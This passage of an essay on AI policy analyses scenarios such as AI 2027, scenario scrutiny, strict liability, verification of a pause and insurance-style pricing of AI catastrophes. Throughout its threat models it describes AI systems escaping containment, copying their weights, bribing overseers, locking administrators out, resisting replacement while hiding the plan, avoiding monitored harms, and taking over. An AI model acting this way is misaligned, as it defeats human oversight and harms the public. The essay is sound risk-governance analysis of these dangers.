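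The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), that the work took five people more than half a year.

*AI 2027* gives its aim as "predictive accuracy" and recommends neither of its endings. It is therefore somewhere between a scenario and a forecast. Because it gives dates, others can check it. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match people generally, though their median dates were later and have since moved back. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of exactly this sequence of events is "extremely small".

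Kokotajlo values the exercise partly for what it taught his team. In one of their games, the players had advanced AI build a working lie detector. The American and Chinese governments could then check each other's compliance with a treaty by questioning each other's leaders every day. But the president also used the machine to test his own staff for loyalty, many of them failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. He says nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before that.

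### Where a law would have to apply

A legislator who wants to prevent the disasters in this story has to deal with both misuse and loss of control, which become urgent at different times and which different people could stop.

In April 2027, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 only internally, so its safety team spends less effort on defences against misuse and more on whether the model has the right goals. A law that applies from the day of release would not yet cover Agent-3, although the company already depends on it. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release to outsiders, so the institute does not see Agent-3.

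Misuse becomes urgent in July, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini. Outside evaluators get it a week earlier, and one of them trains it further on public data about biological weapons and finds it frighteningly good at instructing amateurs. As long as the model runs on OpenBrain's servers, its safeguards hold and terrorists get little out of it. The danger is that someone could steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and remove the safeguards.

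The table sets out what this implies for a drafter.

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| When the danger begins | When outsiders get the model, through release or theft | When the company starts to rely on the model internally |
| Who could stop it | Security staff, outside evaluators, suppliers of dangerous materials | Managers, the safety team, an authority that can see internal use |
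| Measures that fit | Tests before release, checks on users, controls on materials | Monitoring during development, incident reports, power to order a shutdown |
| Measures that would fail | Checks on the model's own goals | Checks on users |

Some measures serve both purposes. Securing a model's weights, for example, helps prevent theft and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. But a law written only with terrorists in mind would probably not cover internal use. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) was concerned with loss of control when it responded to recent cases of AI agents escaping containment. It called for mandatory incident reports, greater visibility into internal deployments, and governments that are ready to respond.

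A good threat model would contain most of this table. The story mainly adds the loophole in the British agreement, which is easy to miss without considering how a company in a hurry would interpret "deployment".

### How to test a proposal with a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies the same question to policy proposals. It asks anyone with a proposal to write down a plausible course of events in which the proposal makes the world better. It calls failure to do so a "big red flag". Success is only a minimum, much as a construction firm has to submit a blueprint to be considered for a contract but needs more than that to win it.

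The test can reveal that a proposal is little more than agreeable words. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of advanced AI, for example, has to say what the countries involved would do, and may find that there is no plan.

Scenarios also tend to expose bad analogies, such as the idea that retraining workers is a sensible response to AI because governments used it in earlier waves of automation. In a scenario where AI can do all knowledge work, displaced office workers move into manual jobs, then lose those jobs too when AI researchers solve robotics.

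Other plans leave out what happens after their goal is met. "Beat China" is a common goal in American AI strategy, and the project quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what the winner would do next. With a year's lead, the United States could sabotage China's projects, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. The goal of beating China is compatible with all three of these very different policies.

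A plan may also depend on somebody ignoring their own interests. Two countries that wanted to race before signing a treaty will probably look for ways out of it afterwards. The project asks "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether each party is doing what serves it best, given what the others do. A reader objected in the comments that leaders such as Donald Trump act on ego or whim, so nobody should treat their countries as rational. The project allows for actors who misjudge their interests or fail to coordinate, but it asks the author to explain why they do.

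### Strict liability in a race

The project uses liability as its example of a policy that misses the main problem. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. If Congress imposed this rule on AI developers in 2026, it would be in force by the autumn of 2027 in the story, when OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to speed up its research fifty times and doesn't know whether the model is aligned. The company may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but shutting the model down gives the lead to DeepCent and the Chinese government.

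Liability is supposed to change a company's calculation. Suppose, using invented figures, that carrying on is worth $500 billion to OpenBrain and brings a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost the world $20 trillion. The expected damage is 0.1 × $20 trillion = $2 trillion, which is four times the gain, so a company that had to pay in full would stop. But a company can't pay more than it has. If OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion, its expected payment is at most 0.1 × $1 trillion = $100 billion, and carrying on is still profitable. If AI takes over, the payment is zero, because no court is left to award damages. DeepCent also has little reason to care about an American statute.

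The AI Futures Project concedes that liability might have prevented some risky public releases earlier on. Supporters of liability can add that they have other dangers in mind. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital network, the courts still exist afterward and can make the developer pay. The project calls this reply "fine", because the two sides can then discuss which future is more plausible. It objects to people who themselves expect a race and misaligned AI but still suggest liability.

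Supporters might also defend liability as one part of a larger package. The project accepts this too, and says its test works best on grand plans. But it would still ask supporters to describe a future in which liability makes the difference, and to consider how likely that future is and how much they had to contrive the story to reach it.

The example somewhat understates what liability could do, because it starts so late. A law passed in 2026 would have had more than a year to influence OpenBrain before the crisis. Insurers could have refused to cover a company that handed its research and cybersecurity to a model it could not check, and nervous directors might have insisted on tighter controls. That may be too hopeful with DeepCent so close behind. Still, the disagreement would now be about what insurers and directors would do in 2026, which people can investigate.

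### A pause that needed preparation

The other example is a mistake the project's authors found in their own work. While planning a new scenario about what governments should do, they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. When they wrote this down, they realised that each country would suspect the other of cheating. A robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist.

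*AI 2027* had already described ways to verify a pause. Countries could use spies and satellites to look for large training runs, but a run might be hidden. Inspectors could confirm that AI chips were switched off, which is reliable but very expensive. Even then, a hidden cluster with 5% of the previous computing power could continue research at roughly 5% of the speed, which would matter more the longer the pause lasted. Both countries could instead fit their chips with sealed devices that report what the chips are doing, if each let the other help to design and install them. In the slowdown ending, these mechanisms are already under development when diplomats discuss a deal in December 2027. The diplomats make no progress, because neither government wants to be seen giving in and neither is convinced that the mechanisms would work.

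So the authors went back and put an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines, earlier in the new story. They say this changed their policy priorities for the present. *AI 2040: Plan A*, their scenario of what should happen, came out in July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, Rodriguez and Cox report. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can check on them.

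An arms control negotiator could have told the authors at the start that verification comes first, and we have only their word that writing the story changed their minds. But the story adds a deadline that the warnings lack. When Anthropic suggested a slowdown in June 2026, it also said that somebody would have to set up enforcement. Putting the events in order shows that governments that want the option of a pause have to start on verification while they are still racing.

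### A critic's test of a Californian bill

The method is also useful to people who reject the idea of human extinction by AI. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote an article for *Reason* headlined *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (Chilson, 2024) examines SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of very large models to take "reasonable care" to avoid "critical harms". AI companies hire red teams to find a model's weaknesses by trying to abuse it. Chilson argued that legislators should test their bills in the same way.

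In one of his scenarios, set in 2030, a security company called MobHit sends out a faulty update that stops millions of computers in California from starting. The update causes $400 million in damage, and one person suffers severe kidney damage when a home dialysis machine fails. MobHit had checked the update with a small subcontractor's tool, which relied partly on Clod, a large model made by a company called Anthropomorphic.

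An ambitious prosecutor looks for somebody to sue. MobHit did not develop the model, and the subcontractor has little money, so the prosecutor picks Anthropomorphic. The bill sets a threshold of $500 million, but it also covers other grave harms of "comparable severity", and the prosecutor argues that $400 million is close enough. The prosecutor also treats the accident as the best evidence that the company did not take the reasonable care the bill requires. Chilson expects many companies in this position to settle, even if they think the law is on their side, because litigation is expensive.

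In his other main scenario, officials want to stop AI development altogether. Developers must send the state a copy of their safety protocol. The officials open an investigation into whether the protocol is adequate and ask a court to halt development until they finish. They also issue guidance that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot be taking reasonable care.

Chilson opposed the bill, and his scenario reflects that by giving judges almost no role. A court might well refuse to apply the catch-all clause to a failed software update. The clause is still a weakness, but a drafter could fix it with a one-line change, such as applying the $500 million threshold to it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so the clause was never tested in court.

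Chilson and the AI Futures Project both ask what people would do if they followed their incentives. Chilson asks this about prosecutors and regulators, while the project asks it mostly about companies and rival governments. A careful legislator would want both analyses. Chilson dismisses the threat from AI as "deeply hypothetical", but his hostile officials are hypothetical too. He defends them by saying that considering edge cases is normal in red teaming, and the same defense applies to AI catastrophe scenarios.

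### Comparing several futures

A policy proposal that works in one scenario may fail in another. The AI Futures Project warns against becoming too attached to a single scenario, and has written others. In one of them, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it.

In scenario planning, planners describe several plausible futures and compare how a policy would do in each, whereas scenario scrutiny checks whether one particular plan holds together. Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends scenario planning for AI because neither AI experts nor professional forecasters have reliably predicted how the technology would develop.

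Planners usually begin with the uncertainties that matter most and combine their possible values. Convergence Analysis, for example, combines three possible dates for human-level AI with three levels of difficulty in making it safe, to get nine scenarios. The combinations can matter more than the separate values. A later date looks better if safety is hard, but an earlier date might be preferable if safety is easy, because the benefits come sooner.

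The number of possible scenarios quickly becomes unmanageable as variables are added. A study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield used four variables with three values each and one with six, which makes 3⁴ × 6 = 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues used fourteen variables and got more than 15 million. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four scenarios.

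The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, which differ mainly in whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates development or many compete. Each scenario has two endings, and the set ranges from a new "AI winter", in which investment dries up, to an explosion of machine intelligence.

The comparison is useful, for example, in judging a ban on publishing the weights of the largest models. In the "Plateau" scenario, progress slows. In one of its endings, "A bright winter", cheap open models are in everyday use and there is no major disaster, so a ban would do more harm than good. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective removes the safeguards from an open model in December 2027, and criminals use the altered versions for a wave of automated hacking. Governments ban the publication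 of such models only after copies have spread everywhere, so an earlier ban would have helped.

In "Big AI", a handful of American companies control the market. In its "Silicon blackmail" ending, the American president stops cloud providers from hosting the training of large open models. Two big American firms suspend their European operations in 2027, which, together with the ban, leaves Europe with few alternatives to the three that stay. Those three use their position to lobby against European regulation, then begin to pause their operations as well.

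"Diplomacy" is the scenario closest to the developers' warnings. In 2026, safety tests on an American model reveal hidden risks, which leads to a pause in development. After a second incident, governments plan a global monitoring agency. The endings differ in whether the countries keep trusting each other.

The Centre does not grade individual policies, but its plots contain enough detail to do so roughly:

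| Policy | A bright winter | Decentralised mayhem | Silicon blackmail | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing the largest models | Loses cheap, local AI for little gain | Helps if it comes early | Deepens Europe's dependence | Makes a pause easier to enforce |
| Stronger cyber and biological defences | Keep crime manageable | Limit the damage | Help against attacks, but not against monopoly | Help against misuse, but not against misaligned AI |
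| Public capacity to test models | Costs a little, rarely needed | Might expose weak safeguards | Gives governments some independent knowledge | Can trigger the pause |

Defences and testing are worth having in all four columns, while the value of the ban depends on which future occurs. The Centre similarly concludes that open models are good for innovation and a check on concentrated power, provided societies invest in defences against misuse.

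This way of choosing favours policies that help a little in every scenario. Better cyber defences would help in almost any set of futures, but they would not have helped OpenBrain decide whether to trust Agent-4. A crash programme for verification would be largely wasted in a bright winter but might be decisive in a race between two superpowers. A government that can fund only one of the two needs to know how probable the race is and how much it stands to lose, and neither the stories nor the grid provides that information.

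## How scenarios are turned into estimates of risk

Insurers estimate the probability and cost of disasters mostly from past claims, but there are none for AI catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a workaround in which one group writes catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurance companies, estimates the probability and losses of each.

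Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of American drug regulation. His co-authors, Carson Ezell, Pratyush Mallick and Alexandria Westray, are at Harvard College. Their paper describes the procedure and proves some results about a mathematical model of it, but reports no trial with real underwriters.

### Events that nobody has listed

Risk assessment usually starts from a list of what can go wrong. Regulators know that a new drug might damage the liver, because many drugs do, and doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs to treat. Even when a trial reveals a harm that nobody predicted, it is normally a known illness. Researchers then mainly need to find out how often it happens.

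In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a worse position, in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues argue that AI puts people in a still worse position, because the list itself is incomplete. Nobody can give an event a probability without first describing it. A statistician could add a line for "anything else", but would have no basis for its probability and no idea how large the loss would be.

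People also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. A town that builds its flood wall only as high as the highest flood on record makes this mistake. According to Carpenter and colleagues, research on cyber insurance has a similar weakness, since even its more advanced methods rely almost entirely on observed events.

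The paper divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined, which it labels *solus Deus scit* ("only God knows"). The invented grid failure belongs to the second class. The model assumes that nobody forgets anything, so an event can move from unimagined to imagined and from imagined to observed, but never back. Given unlimited time, every event that can happen would be observed. Scenarios are meant to identify some of these events before they happen and cause casualties.

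### The Atlanta car bomb

The procedure extends something American insurers already do. Before September 2001, they generally covered terrorism without charging extra. This was a costly case of the Lucretius problem, the mistake of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible. After the attacks, many insurers excluded terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares the largest losses.

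The U.S. Treasury now sends insurers a compulsory annual questionnaire, or "data call", that includes an imaginary attack. In the example that Carpenter and colleagues quote, a car bomb goes off at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium. The scenario specifies the wind speed and direction and names the districts downwind. Each insurer has to estimate what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The scenario changes every year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and the Treasury uses the answers to project what such attacks could do to the programme.

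An insurer can estimate its losses from a bomb because it knows which buildings and employers it covers in the affected streets. It isn't asked how likely the bomb is. The existing practice is therefore a precedent only for the half of dark speculation that estimates losses, which is arguably the easier half.

Having to estimate a rate also changes the role of the details. The chance of a bomb at exactly that corner at exactly that hour is practically zero, but this doesn't matter when underwriters are estimating only what it would cost. Once they have to supply a rate as well, someone must decide which details count, such as whether a bomb at noon or one in Chicago would be the same event. Carpenter and colleagues ask which parts of a narrative are sufficient for an estimate, but leave the question open. For the grid story, it would be sensible to ask for the rate at which an AI agent locks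 the operators out of a large power grid for a week or more, and to treat the heatwave and the month of July as illustration.

### The cycle between writers and underwriters

The procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes one catastrophe narrative.
2. It sends the text to a community of underwriters, who estimate how probable the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
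3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for observed and imagined events into a new total.
5. It publishes the narrative along with the revised estimates.
6. It writes another narrative, and steps 2 to 5 start again.

A narrative in this sense must meet a stricter standard than most scenarios. It names the human and machine actors, links each event to the next through an action by one of them, and includes every step that matters. The exercise therefore also differs from most prediction markets, where people bet on whether a short, vague statement such as "a terrorist attack occurs in Paris" will come true before some date.

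Each round costs money, so the agency needs a rule for when to stop. In the model, the agency should pay for another round as long as the cost does not exceed the expected benefit, which includes better estimates, ideas for precautions and the value of keeping options open. The rule is hard to apply because the benefit depends on what the agency will learn from a narrative nobody has written yet.

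Step 5 carries a risk because terrorists and AI systems can read a published narrative. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a misaligned system might prefer harmful actions that humans have not yet imagined, since humans will be watching for the ones they have already imagined. They suggest keeping some of the scenarios private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to correct errors in them.

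### Adding up the losses

The mathematics comes from insurance. If N(t) is the number of catastrophic events up to time t, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from each, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

Both the number of events and the size of each loss are random. Events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. The expected loss per year is then the rate multiplied by the average loss per event.

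The full model also has a slow trend and small continuous fluctuations, but the procedure is designed to estimate only the sudden jumps. The total would therefore exclude a gradual process such as enfeeblement.

For events that have happened, the estimator uses simple averages. Suppose, to take invented figures, that two AI incidents in four years have cost $0.4 billion altogether. The rate is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 a year and the average loss is $0.2 billion, so the expected loss is 0.5 × $0.2 billion = $0.1 billion a year. Even this rate is uncertain. Its variance is the rate divided by the number of years, so its standard error is √(0.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.35, or about 70% of the rate.

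Underwriters have no past cases to count for imagined events, so they estimate both the frequency and the cost themselves. Suppose they agree that a grid failure would cost $100 billion but cannot agree on how often to expect one.

| | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed incidents | 0.5 | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Grid failure at the higher rate | 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
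| Grid failure at the lower rate | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $0.1 billion |

Carpenter and colleagues call the sum of the observed and imagined parts the process-knowable risk estimate. It leaves out whatever nobody has imagined. The observed incidents alone come to $0.1 billion a year. Adding the scenario raises the estimate to $0.2 billion at the lower rate and $1.1 billion at the higher one, so the size of the increase depends on a guess about the rate.

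The average also doesn't show how uneven the losses would be. At a rate of 1 in 100, about 99 years out of 100 would have no grid failure. The standard deviation of the annual loss from grid failures is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10, or $10 billion, ten times the average. This figure may matter more to an insurer than the average, because an insurer has to hold enough money to cover a year with a failure.

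### The comparison with observed events alone

Carpenter and colleagues compare their estimate with that of an analyst who writes no scenarios. This analyst knows about every observed event but picks up an imagined one only with probability π, perhaps from casual conversation. For each category of risk, the analyst's bias is

(π − 1) × rate × average loss.

If π is 0.3 and the underwriters estimate the probability of the grid failure at 1 in 100, the bias is −0.7 × $1 billion, so the analyst's total is $0.7 billion a year too low. If analysts gradually start to think about such events without being paid to, the bias is largest in the early rounds.

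However, "too low" here means lower than the procedure's own estimate, not lower than the true risk. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, so the true expected loss is $0.01 billion a year. Underwriters who said 1 in 100 would overestimate the loss by $0.99 billion. An analyst who had never heard of the scenario would underestimate it by only $0.01 billion, but the formula would still give that analyst a bias of −$1 billion. The result therefore shows that people who leave out imagined events get smaller totals than people who include them, which is true by construction. Whether their totals are less accurate depends on how good the guesses are.

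Adding a single imagined event, with a correct figure for its loss, brings the total closer to the truth only if the guessed rate is less than twice the true rate. That standard is hard to meet for an event that has never happened. A regulator may still prefer a total that is too high to one that is too low, but the model does not justify that preference, which is a judgment about which error does more damage.

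Carpenter and colleagues recognise part of the problem, which they call "hyperanxiety". An exaggerated estimate could push the total over a "red line" at which a regulator would delay or prohibit AI, a mistake that an analyst who ignored the scenario would avoid. Yet they write that even biased speculation gives better risk estimates than none, provided that it keeps producing new scenarios. By the arithmetic above, that is true only when the guesses are not far too high.

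### What the model recommends

The main safeguard against exaggeration is to have different people write the scenarios and underwrite them. Someone who has spent a month writing a catastrophe scenario may come to believe in it, while an underwriter can read it with detachment and return a rate near zero. Carpenter and colleagues expect this separation to temper both overreaction and complacency.

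The arrangement is sensible, but the model assumes that it works, because it assumes that the two groups are independent and that the underwriters lower their estimate of the rate as the story becomes more exaggerated. The paper says that how they make this adjustment is outside its analysis and probably depends on their experience and expertise. Real underwriters without any claims data might well rely on a published number such as Evan Hubinger's, which the writers will also have read, and then the two groups would not be fully independent.

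Underwriters also lack their usual reason to be careful, because nobody in this procedure has to sell a policy at the rate they give. An insurer that charges too little for car insurance finds out within a year or so because it loses money. An underwriter in this procedure could be wrong by a factor of ten for a whole career without losing any.

The second recommendation is to work on several categories of risk in parallel. The total expected loss is the sum across categories, so an analyst who studies only cyberattacks misses all of the biological risk, however good the cyber estimate is. But this sum is accurate only if the scenarios don't overlap. If the $100 billion for the grid failure already includes losses from bank closures, the analyst must not count those losses again in a separate scenario about a banking collapse.

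Real catastrophes also tend to cluster, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. Criminals may carry out a series of attacks after someone discovers a new weakness, and a power failure can disrupt transport and financial markets. Clustering need not change the average annual loss, but it makes the worst years worse than the model implies. Carpenter and colleagues think the model could be modified to account for this.

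Finally, they recommend "thick" narratives with a lot of causal detail. More detail reduces the underwriters' errors about the size of the loss, but this affects only the model's term for the variance, not the one for the average. A detailed narrative might give a better idea of how far the cost of a grid failure could depart from $100 billion, but in the model it doesn't help determine whether the rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

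Detail is of more practical use in finding precautions. The paper recommends narratives with at least one pivotal step, where a different action would have prevented the catastrophe or reduced its cost. Underwriters can then price the scenario with and without that action. If manual switches at every substation would reduce the loss from $100 billion to $10 billion, they are worth $0.9 billion a year at the higher rate of 1% and $0.09 billion at the lower rate of 0.1%. A legislator could compare these figures with the cost of the switches.

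### Twelve scenarios with prices

Nobody has yet published the results of a full cycle, but the *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, attempted something close to the half that estimates losses. It reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and identified 40 scenarios. To count as a scenario, a passage had to explain in detail how an outcome would come about, as a story or an argument, and fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of the 40 described the outcome precisely enough to estimate its economic cost.

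For about half of the 12, Stix and colleagues could use an existing estimate for the same or a similar event. They estimated the rest with rough calculations.

| Outcome | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI steals money to bribe its overseers | "Billions of dollars" in the scenario | $3 billion | $2–5 billion |
| AI email assistants make people anxious | Medical costs for an extra 1% of American adults | $6.3 billion a year | – |
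| Long blackouts in the US and the EU | Value of undelivered electricity | $2.26 trillion | $0.82–3.69 trillion |
| AI-driven clashes between the US and China | Forecasts for a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | $1–10 trillion |
| Security AI locks administrators out of critical systems | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole US | $13.3 trillion | $1.28–25.4 trillion |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with AI's help | Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | $13.8–15 trillion |
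| Automated companies that humanity has to shut down | First three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | – |
| AI releases a highly lethal virus | Deaths of 25% to 35% of humanity, at $50,000 each | $120 trillion | $100–140 trillion |
| Human extinction (four scenarios, including *AI 2027*) | World wealth and a value per life | $543.5 trillion | $487–600 trillion |

In the blackout scenario, for example, AI systems that manage the grid cut off customers to balance supply and demand. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of demand in the US and the EU would go unmet for three months, or about 82 million to 246 million megawatt-hours. They valued each lost megawatt-hour at $10,000 for the low estimate and $15,000 for the high one, then averaged the two totals, $0.82 trillion and $3.69 trillion.

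The original story contains none of these assumptions, and others would be just as reasonable. The estimate for the scenario with the locked-out administrators varies twentyfold depending on which hurricane is used for comparison. Maria did damage equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's annual output, so the upper figure assumes that a failure of American hospitals, ports and banks would hurt the whole country about as badly as Maria hurt Puerto Rico. Insurers who receive the Atlanta scenario have a much easier task because they can look up the addresses.

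The Playbook uses the prices to sort scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm would be to stop. Events below about $1.4 billion, a threshold based on a federal risk assessment, count as "deviation" rather than loss of control. All 12 scenarios are above the threshold. The same dollar figure is used for both severity and persistence, so the graph that plots one against the other contains only one measurement.

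Stix and colleagues declined to assign probabilities, so the email scenario and the lethal virus appear side by side with nothing to indicate which is more likely. If their figure for the blackouts is right, the expected loss would be $22.6 billion a year at an annual probability of 1 in 100 and $2.26 billion at 1 in 1,000. Of the 40 scenarios, 28 were too vague to price, so underwriters could not work from the existing literature and would need narratives written for the purpose.

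### Where the rates would come from

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reviewed the research and held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Their review found that scenarios of AI catastrophe have become more sophisticated, but that methods for assigning them probabilities, or for comparing their importance systematically, remain limited. Dark speculation needs such methods, and sending scenarios to underwriters can fill the gap only if the underwriters have a method.

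Methods exist for parts of the problem. Jackson and colleagues describe one by Murray and others that splits a scenario into the frequency of attempts, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage if it does. Historical data supply a baseline without AI. Experts then look at how well a model does on relevant tests and estimate a range for how much it would raise each number. A computer draws thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a range for the annual damage. Researchers have applied the method to cyberattacks, where past attacks supply the baseline, but loss of control has no such history.

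Splitting a scenario into steps also creates a difficulty, because the steps may depend on one another. Suppose the grid failure requires three things, each with a 1 in 10 chance in any year: an agent that can write to the backups, an agent that tries to avoid replacement, and engineers who fail to notice. If the steps are independent, the rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But an agent clever enough to plan its own survival may also be clever enough to hide the plan. If the third step always follows from the second, the rate is 1 in 100. The underwriters in the earlier example could therefore agree on the chance of each step and still differ tenfold on the overall rate.

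Most current models assume that the quantities they combine are independent, although Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since AI capabilities tend to improve together. Modelling the connections properly becomes unmanageable as the number of quantities grows, because five quantities have 10 pairs that might be related and ten have 45. Workshop participants doubted that the available data could support such complex models, and worried that the detail would give a false sense of accuracy.

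Few specialists in biology or power grids also know enough about AI to estimate these risks, and it isn't clear whether good general forecasters can make up for that on highly technical questions. Some researchers use language models to play the experts. This costs little, but it relies on the same kind of system whose risks are being estimated. The participants were divided on the idea. Some were concerned about the lack of evidence, but there was strong interest in testing it.

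Nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic AI risk against past events, as engineers check flood models against records of floods. No AI catastrophe has been recorded, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Participants suggested partial checks instead, such as varying each input to see how much the result changes.

They also noted that a model covers only some of the possible scenarios, so many estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help to rank precautions, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Dark speculation excludes unimagined events by design, so its total is a lower bound only if the rates for the imagined events are not overestimated.

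These weaknesses matter less when choosing between precautions. Jackson and colleagues argue that models can produce very different estimates of a risk but the same ranking of remedies. In the invented example, suppose that for the same money a government could either install the manual switches or halve the cost of ordinary incidents, which would save $0.05 billion a year. The switches would save more at a rate of either 1 in 100 ($0.9 billion) or 1 in 1,000 ($0.09 billion), so the dispute about the rate doesn't affect the choice. The break-even rate is about 1 in 1,800 (0.05 ÷ 90), below which halving the cost of ordinary incidents would save more. Underwriters who could never agree on a rate might still agree that it is higher than this.

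### What insurance can cover

A loss that can be estimated may still be uninsurable. Even the terrorism programme has a limit. The Treasury must notify Congress when it estimates that insured losses will reach $100 billion in a calendar year, according to U.S. Treasury's *TRIP 05 Instructions*. A draft of U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2008) describes the same figure as a cap on annual liability and allows for policyholders to receive only part of what they claimed.

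The invented grid failure would use up the whole amount. The Playbook's lowest figure for the blackouts, $820 billion, is more than eight times that amount, although it covers all economic losses and insurance would pay for only part of them. Anthropic has warned investors that the losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover, which is plausible on these numbers.

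Part of the problem is timing. At a rate of 1 in 100, a fair premium for the grid failure is $1 billion a year before costs and profit. An insurer would need a century of premiums to pay for one failure, which might happen in the third year. House fires don't pose this problem because an insurer covers many thousands of houses and only a few burn down in any year. When a catastrophe hits everyone at once, the losses aren't spread out in this way, so somebody has to provide the money in advance or be able to raise it afterwards, as a government can.

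Carpenter and colleagues want to use underwriters' skill in estimation, and their proposal does not depend on a market for AI catastrophe insurance. They say that governments will need to know the possible losses if the public ends up paying for them. This is a good argument when the disaster is large but survivable.

### Whether extinction has a price

Insurance could not cover extinction because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. A government might still want to put a figure on the loss, so that it can compare precautions against extinction with other uses of its money. The Playbook's figure of $543.5 trillion is the average of two very different quantities. The first is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the grounds that all of it would lose its value. The second is $600 trillion, an estimate by the American judge Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000.

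The second figure doesn't fit the rest of the table. At $50,000 per life, $600 trillion corresponds to 12 billion lives, but the estimate for the lethal virus uses a world population of about 8 billion. With that population, extinction would cost $400 trillion. The value per life is also far below the figure of more than $10 million that American federal agencies have often used when assessing safety rules. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, roughly 130 times the Playbook's figure. Neither calculation includes people who would otherwise have been born later.

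Such differences decide the outcome of a cost-benefit analysis. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1.05% a year. Combined with the Playbook's price, it gives an expected loss of $5.7 trillion a year, or about 5% of the world's annual output. Valuing each life at $10 million instead raises the expected loss to $840 trillion a year, more than seven times the world's annual output. The two estimates differ only in the convention used to value a life, but a finance ministry could weigh the first against other programmes, while the second would justify almost any expense.

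The method doesn't work if extinction is infinitely bad, as some people would say it is. The loss formula works only with a finite average loss, because any rate above zero multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite. A chance of 1 in 100 and a chance of 1 in a trillion would give the same answer, so there would be no point in asking underwriters for a rate. Carpenter and colleagues mention this case in a footnote, as a formal version of the naive rule that any scenario about the end of the world calls for the strictest regulation. They want the exercise to also consider how humanity would probably respond.

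Any price put on extinction is therefore one that somebody has chosen. Trying different prices may help to check whether a conclusion depends on that choice, but the price doesn't measure anything in the way that the value of undelivered electricity does. A regulator can also limit the probability without using a price, as Wasil and colleagues propose. Somebody would still have to show that a system meets the limit, and some critics deny that anyone can give a meaningful probability of extinction.

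## The view that neither scenarios nor warnings should guide policy

A third group of critics thinks governments should set aside both developers' warnings and catastrophe scenarios, and regulate AI for what it does now or will do soon. Some are computer scientists who distrust forecasts, one studies internet governance, and others worry mainly about the power of large technology companies. Most accept that AI can do serious harm, and several accept that extinction is possible.

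### Three ways to justify a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay written before 2025, that governments should not rely on forecasts of extinction by AI. They don't object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them privately. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works for extinction by AI.

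One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents, different choices might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides evidence about whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

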